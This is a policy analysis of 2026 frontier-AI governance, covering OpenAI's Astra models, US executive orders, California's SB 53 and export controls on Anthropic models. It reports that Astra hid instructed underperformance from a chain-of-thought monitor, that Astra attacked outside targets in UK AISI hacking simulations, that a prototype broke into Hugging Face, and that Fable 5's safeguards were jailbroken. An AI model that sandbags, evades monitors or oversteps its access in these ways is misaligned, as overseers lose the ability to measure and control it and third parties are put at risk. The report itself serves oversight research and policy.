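This monitor depends heavily on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of cases, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if it tried to underperform in secret. Hidden underperformance cannot explain a Critical rating, but it could in principle hide an ability in biology,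 where OpenAI rated Astra High, or in AI self-improvement, where Astra came out below High. OpenAI's evidence comes mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and it has not caught Astra doing this unprompted in those areas.

### What government did

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had access to Astra, and OpenAI published its findings in the system card. AISI placed the model in simulated hacking challenges where an internet connection seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. Its methods included inventing identities and trying to slip malicious code into other people's software projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked them in 2 of 500 runs. In *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain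 attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, Constantin (2026) later reported a higher rate, perhaps from a different set of runs. The attacks involved no real systems. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake, and AISI could not yet tell how much this affected its behaviour.

OpenAI had run its own test with a similar purpose, based on the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the forbidden target in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. AISI, a public body with limited time, had found a kind of misbehaviour that this test missed. On 9 September, after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a note to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. It already had AISI's results when it released the model.

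AISI's published work on Astra covers the model's behaviour and how easily others can monitor it. AISI ran out of time to test how well Astra could evade monitors while working as an agent. Irregular is the only outside tester named in the card for cyber capability, the subject of the Critical finding.

Less is publicly known about the American side. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that Altman confirmed the Trump administration had reviewed Astra before release. He called the review a "productive process" and stressed that it was voluntary, adding "but we of course did it". It took place under a federal framework that the White House does not plan to publish. Neither OpenAI nor the administration has said publicly which officials took part, what they tested or what they concluded.

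CAISI would be the natural body to run such tests, but it does not seem to have published anything on Astra, although NIST, the standards agency that houses it, lists work on Chinese models from the same months. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), by November CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It may therefore have tested Astra thoroughly and kept the results private.

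There also seems to be no official statement that approves the release, delays it or sets terms for it. The administration had been willing to intervene in June, when it asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to partners that the government approved, as Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported. Officials may have been satisfied with Astra, or may have asked for changes in private. OpenAI has published its internal decision process, in which the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and the company's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient.

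### The model OpenAI held back

Less than a month later, on 28 September, news came out that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) reported that the company said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization". This was close to the weakness that AISI had found in the first Astra. The problem was how the model behaved, not a new capability tier, and again the decision seems to have been OpenAI's alone. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

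### Did the framework work?

There is a good case that OpenAI acted in good faith and that its framework was more than cosmetic. It announced a finding that was bad for its launch plans within a day of reaching it, stopped work that it could have continued, and spent heavily on monitoring. It also published results that embarrassed it, including AISI's. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the best evidence, since the company gave up a planned release when no threshold in the framework required it to.

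The framework deserves only part of the credit. It did not prevent the Hugging Face incident, which prompted the first pause and much of the new security. It also lacked a standard for resuming work on a possibly Critical model, so OpenAI had to write one during the pause. A company under more financial pressure, or with less cautious leaders, could have followed the same framework and written a weaker standard.

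The objection that OpenAI judged its own case applies even if it judged well. Outsiders can check some of the test results, but the full report on safeguards is confidential, partly because it could help attackers. No public body had to agree that the new controls were adequate, that training could restart on 28 August, or that Astra was safe to release on 3 September. Under the voluntary process, the US reviewers could have said they disagreed, but OpenAI could still have gone ahead unless another law prevented it.

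Astra was also an easy case in that the company and its critics agreed the model was dangerous. The prototype that attacked Hugging Face is a better test of the arrangement, because in that case outside experts thought a model had crossed the threshold and OpenAI had not said so. Casar gave the company until 15 September to explain how it had classified the models, but a letter from a member of Congress cannot compel an answer.

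## Would the US government know, and could it test the model first?

No federal law seems to require a developer to tell the federal government that a model has reached its most severe capability threshold, or to hand the model over for testing. Federal officials rely on a presidential order that invites developers to do both, on voluntary testing agreements, and on whatever pressure they can apply. California imposes binding duties on developers, and New York will from 1 January 2027, but both states mainly require them to publish documents and report incidents.

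President Biden created a federal reporting duty in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their safety-test results. In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office (Axios, *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026), and BIS never finalised the rule.

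### The order of June 2026

Trump signed the current order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. Much of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending government networks and critical infrastructure. Section 3 covers frontier models. It gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a testing process and a framework for cooperation.

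The testing process is a classified set of benchmarks for "advanced cyber capabilities", which officials use to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting several other officials. Because the threshold is about hacking, a model that could help design a new pathogen or automate AI research might be in its developer's top tier and still fall outside the order. A developer can't easily work out for itself whether a model is covered, because officials share their assessments only "as appropriate".

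The framework is voluntary. It lets a developer ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The 30 days come before the planned release to those partners, which may be well before the public release. If a developer intends to keep a model for internal use, there is no release date to count back from, and the order contains no request for access.

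Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stops officials from reading a licensing power into Section 3, but Section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls, which rest on a separate statute, against two Anthropic models. In July, a White House official cited the order as proof that developers alone decide when to release a model, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July described it as barring any mandatory licence. Both descriptions are broader than the text. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under Section 3(c) alone.

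Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that even without Section 3(c), the president could not have used this order to create a licensing system, because the order cites no statute that would allow one.

### The framework nobody outside can read

The White House met the 1 August deadline but did not publish the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August its staff went through the framework with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people briefed on those meetings.

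According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework applies to closed models, whose weights the developer does not publish, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". Its scope may be wider than the order's cyber threshold, since a model that helps build biological weapons is surely a national security risk. But it leaves out open models, which nobody can recall after release.

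Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review. Meanwhile, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If that's right, a developer that joins the scheme accepts limits on its internal use of the model for up to a month, and those limits would be the only known part of the framework that addresses the dangers a model poses before its release.

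However, officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. By then, a developer may have been using the model internally for months. It is not publicly known whether reviewers get a low-refusal version of the model, which they would need to measure its full abilities.

A coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) objected to the secrecy in a letter to Trump on 9 September, urging the administration to publish the framework and develop it openly. The administration had not done so by 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to the UK AI Security Institute, whose tests of Astra found behaviour that OpenAI's own tests had missed.

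There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmarks secret, because a developer that knew the tests could train a model to score just under the threshold. The case for hiding the whole procedure is weaker. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with nobody outside to catch a mistake. It suggests using research centres that the government already funds for defence work, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, while cleared agencies would still make the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers.

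The accord that six developers signed with Trump on 29 September does little to fill the gap. Its commitments bind the companies only morally, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, so no agency can enforce them.

### Testing by agreement

Before the order, the federal government tested unreleased models mostly through CAISI. Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test models before release since 2024, and according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, many of the other leading developers agreed to do so in May 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the new order as a continuation of this voluntary testing and partnership, but with more attention to security threats and less to whether AI systems behave as intended. The order does not mention CAISI.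 It gives the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and a consultative role to the Commerce Department.

The James Madison Institute favours building on this arrangement. A developer with a materially new capability could share the model with CAISI a few weeks before release, giving the government time to find threats and coordinate a response. This would not need a new law. The institute fears that a compulsory checkpoint would eventually become a political tool, which is a fair worry under any administration.

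But voluntary testing requires the developer to be willing to share a model and to realise that it is worth testing. OpenAI had underestimated the prototype that broke into Hugging Face, so even a company that intended to share its dangerous models with CAISI might not have sent that one.

### How a request held back GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the White House showed that it could delay a model's release without issuing an order. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Axios reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

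OpenAI complied, and on 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved the companies' participation, whereas OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had shared their names with the government. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI fully released the model on 9 July.

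OpenAI had not placed GPT-5.6 Sol in its top tier. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete attack by itself. The government was therefore using its own view of the danger rather than relying only on OpenAI's tier.

A White House official later denied that the administration had given a "green light", telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted". That seems to describe the law correctly, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI went along with a request it disliked. Altman wrote publicly that the company had been planning an open launch, and OpenAI argued in its announcement that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

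The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* attributes OpenAI's compliance to the export order the Commerce Department had issued against Anthropic two weeks earlier, which showed every developer what might follow a refusal. The Center is on the left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion. Its author had argued when Trump signed the June order that the voluntary programme would work as an involuntary approval system, and saw the treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI as proof.

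OpenAI says a limited preview was the fastest way to a wide release, and according to The Information, Altman told staff the same. Staggered release also had a precedent in the industry, since Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to selected partners in April. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, so their discussions began before the export order.

These explanations are compatible. Complying was the fastest route only if OpenAI expected a refusal to cause a longer delay, and the Anthropic case gave it an obvious reason to expect that. No public evidence shows that an official explicitly threatened OpenAI, but a threat was hardly necessary, because the request worked largely due to the government's recent use of a legal power against Anthropic.

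This method has drawbacks. A request gives a company no formal order to challenge, and officials do not have to give reasons or treat rivals alike. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that secretly lets only one political party have a new model before an election. Officials also cannot ask a company to hold back a top-tier model that they have never heard of. The White House knew about GPT-5.6 because OpenAI had told it.

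### What California requires

California has the most developed reporting law in the country, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

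SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased model weights and manages catastrophic risk from internal use. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, through certain causes, including expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

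The duty to follow the framework could make a company's promise legally binding, depending on which document contains the promise. OpenAI's commitment to halt development of a Critical model is in its Preparedness Framework, but the company wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework for California. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document for the state. Both companies could therefore argue that their best-known commitments are voluntary, and it's uncertain how a court would respond.

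Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that large developers' reports also summarize the company's catastrophic risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. Because the report may not appear until release, an official who relied on it might not learn of a dangerous model before customers did.

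Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to model weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

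The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

These definitions are so narrow that the break-in at Hugging Face, one of the most serious AI incidents of the year, may not have been reportable, even though California passed the law with this kind of event in mind. As far as is known, the break-in injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so only the last category could plausibly cover it. OpenAI's models did get past the company's controls, and the test was meant to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. But OpenAI could argue that the models exploited a software flaw without deceiving anyone.

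The law comes closest to requiring developers to report the top tier in its provision on internal use. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and gives to the office in writing. Cal OES has set up a confidential channel for these summaries and for incident reports. The office receives a summary of the company's own conclusions, and the law does not entitle it to examine the model.

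The public sees very little of this because the law exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from public-records requests. Even the versions sent to legislators may be redacted, according to CalMatters (2025). The version of the code published by Counsel Stack allows the state to pass some reports to the federal government after weighing trade secrets and national security. This appears to cover companies' incident reports and employees' reports but not the internal-use summaries, so a federal agency might not receive the documents most useful to it.

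SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a breach of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. An engineer on another team who saw an alarming test result would have to rely on more general laws.

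### Penalties, enforcement and the missing veto

California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Such a developer has at least $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine for one violation is at most 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue. A company may worry more about publicity or about being fined for several violations at once.

The first public dispute came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It is unclear whether the attorney general has sought a penalty from any developer. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still discussed basic choices, including which companies the law should cover and how the state should sort incident reports. The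 Office of Emergency Services will begin publishing anonymised summaries of those reports in 2027, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

No official can use SB 53 to block a model. The Reason Foundation sees this as a strength, because disclosure leaves developers free to experiment while the state gathers evidence about real risks. Singer and colleagues also defend the law as a way to produce evidence, but argue that California must become better at evaluating models and get fuller reports of serious incidents. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and let the attorney general ask a court to intervene.

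In 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have banned deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. The amended act drops the ban and takes much of its wording from SB 53. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

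From then on, large developers must also publish and follow a framework in New York. They must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, whereas California usually allows 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act has no whistleblower section like California's, but New York's general labour law protects employees who report a substantial danger to public health or safety. Singer and colleagues report that Illinois has since adopted a similar framework.

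The Trump administration would prefer a single national standard. The president told advisers in an order of 11 December 2025 to work with Congress on a law that would override state AI laws (summarised by Morrison Foerster, 2025). The order also directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state laws in court. But a president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order, and SB 53 was still in effect when Singer and colleagues wrote in November 2026. If Congress did override the state laws without replacing them, the only compulsory source of information about internal use would be lost.

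### A finding on a Monday

Suppose that on Monday 7 December 2026, a large developer based in California concludes that an unreleased model belongs in its top capability tier. Its staff have been using the model internally, nobody has been harmed, and the model has not deceived anyone. American law then requires the following.

| Whom might the developer have to tell? | Must it tell them? | By when? | Provision |
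|---|---|---|---|
| The federal government | No. It may ask whether the model is covered and offer access. | No deadline | Executive Order 14409, section 3(b) |
| California's Office of Emergency Services, about an incident | No, because a finding about capability is not an incident. | No deadline | Business and Professions Code, section 22757.13 |
| The same office, about internal use | Yes, if the company has assessed the catastrophic risk from using the model internally. A summary is enough. | The next quarterly filing, or the date on the company's own schedule | Section 22757.12(d) |
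| The public | Yes, if it releases the model. | On or before the day of release | Section 22757.12(c) |
| New York | No. The law is not yet in force, and from January its incident deadline would not apply to a mere finding. | No deadline | RAISE Act |

If the company made its last quarterly filing on Friday 4 December, the next might not be due until early March 2027. Before then, it could train the model further, give it to thousands of employees or use it to write the code for its successor. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after first warning about it publicly.

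A safety incident would change the dates. If the company discovers on Tuesday that the model deceived its monitors during ordinary work, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, it must report this to California by 23 December. If it discovers an incident that puts lives in imminent danger, it must report it by Wednesday.

Even without an incident, SB 53 forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. If a reporter asks about the model, a spokesperson may decline to answer but may not falsely reassure the reporter about that risk. Federal officials could also ask the company directly, and it might well tell them, as OpenAI did with its plans for Astra.

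Otherwise, the federal government's best chance of hearing about the finding that week is probably through an employee. A member of the company's risk team who reasonably believed that the finding revealed a specific and substantial danger to the public could report it to a federal authority the same day, and SB 53 would forbid the company to retaliate. The agency that received the report would still need the company's consent, or authority under some other law, to test the model.

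## Can export-control law take a model offline?

In June 2026 the US government used export-control law to take two AI models offline for everyone, including Americans. The Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national used Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off. The controls lasted 18 days and ended before any court ruled on them. The department can clearly control some transfers of a model, but it is doubtful that the law covers ordinary use over the internet. The law does not cover a model that a company keeps in the United States for its American staff.

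### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government several times about the planned release of Fable 5 and that officials did not object, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

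On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its own researchers, who had bypassed some of the safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government phoned at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details.

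The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users lost access by about 10 pm. The phone call, more than four hours before the letter, had set a 90-minute deadline to comply. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that sued over the order, wrongly attributes that deadline to the letter. Until the letter arrived, Anthropic faced a demand but no licence requirement.

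The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls on civilian technology with military uses. It can send an individual company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a given export immediately and without public rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment, usually to stop sales to particular buyers in China.

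This letter was much broader. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence to send the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the rule also covered many of Anthropic's employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

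The order did not depend on a developer's capability tiers. Anthropic's framework has no cyber threshold, so the government had no top-tier finding from the company to act on.

### The dispute over the weakness

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The two sides disagreed about how much this mattered.

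*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's version of events, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both the company and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

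Anthropic called the finding narrow. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw the report at Anthropic's request, thought the government's response was disproportionate. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

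Anthropic's comparison is the most useful public evidence, because withdrawing Fable 5 protects very little if weaker models can do the same thing. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and the government does not appear to have published its own assessment. The comparison also doesn't address the worry that someone who finds one small gap in Fable 5's safeguards may go on to find a larger one. Those safeguards were all that kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, and Anthropic had written that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of those abilities.

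### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and talks continued until Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June. He wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions and that Lutnick could change the list "at any time". Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because officials could approve its few users by name.

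Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. He wrote in a letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), that a licence was "no longer required", including for deemed exports. He listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

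Anthropic announced more detailed commitments the same day. It would give government partners early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It would also notify officials of significant jailbreaks and provide staff and computing power for joint research. None of these commitments is in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had also worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the department's testing centre, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

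The order worked in that officials got a fix and a promise of better access in less than three weeks. But as Spencer Fane points out, Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic cannot easily tell what would count as a breach, and other developers cannot tell whether the same terms would apply to them.

### Do the cited laws support a worldwide rule?

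Lutnick cited two provisions. One, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and requires the Commerce Secretary to control exports of emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The Secretary may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", so Congress expressly approved is-informed letters for this purpose.

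However, the secretary may control only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Under that subsection, several agencies identify the technologies together. They must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, whether controls would stop it spreading, and how controls would affect its development in the United States. They must also allow a period for public comment. The department does not appear to have identified Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in this way, and it could hardly have done so in the three days after their release.

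In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, two House members from each party asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the is-informed letter had not required one, according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler may be right about is-informed letters in general, but a company that receives one under section 4817 can still ask when the agencies identified the technology.

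The government could reply that an interim control is meant for the period before the agencies finish their work, since a control that had to wait for public comment would not really be interim. This reading makes some practical sense, but it is hard to reconcile with the text, which allows interim controls only on technology already identified under subsection (a).

If the agencies had identified the models properly, section 4817 might have supported a worldwide rule. The secretary must consider existing lists of restricted countries and the likely users of a technology, and must require a licence for countries under a US embargo. These are minimum duties, and nothing in the section limits controls to particular countries. The department need not require licences for certain sales of finished products that a company generally offers its customers, but it may choose to.

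The other provision is section 744.22 of the export regulations, reproduced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets the bureau require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries. These are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and the members of two country groups that include Iran, North Korea and Cuba. A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services or national guard. A military-intelligence end use is developing, running, repairing or otherwise working on listed military items to support such an organisation.

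The government has a reasonable case that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would want Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) criticizes the order but accepts that the model's reported offensive abilities give this concern a factual basis. Officials could add that a spy can open an account through a company in any country, so a control limited to China and Russia would be easy to evade. That might justify strict checks on foreign customers everywhere, and perhaps a temporary ban while Anthropic set up the checks.

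The rule Lutnick imposed is much harder to justify. A Canadian law office and a British engineer at Anthropic both needed licences, although nobody had linked either to the military intelligence of a listed country. The regulation also requires BIS to review applications with a presumption of denial, which makes sense for someone who wants to supply Russian military intelligence but would be strange for a hospital in Toronto. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to cover every foreign person regardless of country or use.

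Both provisions also apply only if there is something to control. The export regulations cover goods, software and technology. They define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not identify that item. A Biden administration rule would have put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration stopped enforcing it in 2025. An item can be subject to the regulations without being on that list, so models could still be covered. Without the rule, however, the department had no published definition of a controlled model to rely on.

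### Is using a model an export?

Most of the people who lost access were customers who typed requests and read the answers. The weights stayed on servers. The order can lawfully cover these customers only if using the model counts as an export.

An export ordinarily means sending or taking an item out of the United States. The regulations also cover deemed exports, in which someone inside the country releases technology or source code to a foreign national. The law treats this as an export to the foreign national's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an American engineer shows controlled chip designs to an Indian colleague in Texas, the company may need the same licence as it would to send the designs to India.

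The definition of a release therefore matters. Under *Release*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), technology or source code is released when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals it, or when someone shares it in speech or writing. A Fable 5 customer doesn't see the model's weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that calling this a release would be "a considerable stretch", and notes that BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not enough.

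BIS had also addressed remote software more directly in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. It took the view that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and Mayer Brown reports that they were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent the letter. An agency may change its interpretation of a rule, but it is normally expected to explain the change, and Lutnick's letter apparently gave no explanation.

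In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the export regulations. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both infer that existing law does not cover such access, since otherwise the House would not have needed the bill. The bill is useful evidence but not conclusive, because one chamber passed it years after Congress wrote the current statute, and legislators sometimes pass laws to remove doubt about powers an agency may already have. Even if the bill became law, BIS would have to show that the model itself was an item subject to the regulations.

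Anthropic might also have relied on the exception for published software. Under Section 734.7, the regulations do not cover software that its owner has made widely available to the public. Letting someone use Fable 5 is an export only if it releases the software to them, and in that case Anthropic had arguably released it to hundreds of millions of people, so the exception should apply. The government's best answer is probably that Anthropic sold access on its own terms and already blocked users in adversary countries, so the model was never freely available. The exception would not help with Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

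Once a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, the same exception would probably put them outside the regulations, even if the model posed a greater risk than one its developer could still switch off.

### The government's best replies

One reply relies on distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract abilities from its models this way. Officials could argue that if customers can reconstruct much of a model from its answers, giving them access amounts to handing over the technology.

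The Harvard Law Review essay answers by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it to object code, which a computer runs. A determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, the possibility of distilling Fable 5 from its answers should not make every answer a controlled release.

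This answer is convincing for an ordinary customer, but less so for a laboratory that is already running thousands of accounts to copy the model. The department could reasonably try to stop that laboratory, or require Anthropic to detect such activity. It would still struggle to explain why the risk requires a licence for an employee who asks for help with a spreadsheet.

Officials could also treat the model's answers, rather than the model, as the controlled technology. Rozenshtein notes that an answer might contain information necessary to develop or use something already under export control, such as software for cyberattacks. This approach avoids the argument about release, because a user plainly receives the answer. The case would be stronger for Mythos 5, which can find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert, than for Fable 5, whose safeguards blocked most requests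 for that kind of help.

However, Lutnick's letter imposed controls on the models themselves and did not specify any kind of answer. To justify banning every answer, the department would have to show that Fable 5's safeguards could not block the dangerous ones. The two sides disagreed on this factual question, and the department's own testers later praised the safeguards. Rozenshtein still considers the legal framework plausible on its face, and thinks it applies most clearly to model weights and least clearly to remote use.

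### What could a court have done?

Courts have less power over export controls than over most government decisions. Normally a company can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside arbitrary or unlawful agency action. Section 4821 in the U.S. Code exempts export-control functions from that act's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. ACUS, a federal body that studies how agencies work, said a similar exemption in an earlier export law made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable".

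Despite the exemption, a company can still argue that an official who goes beyond the export-control statute is not exercising a function under it. Courts have long heard claims that officials acted without any statutory authority, but such claims are difficult to win, particularly when the government invokes national security. The exemption also does not remove the comment period in section 4817, because the export-control statute itself requires it.

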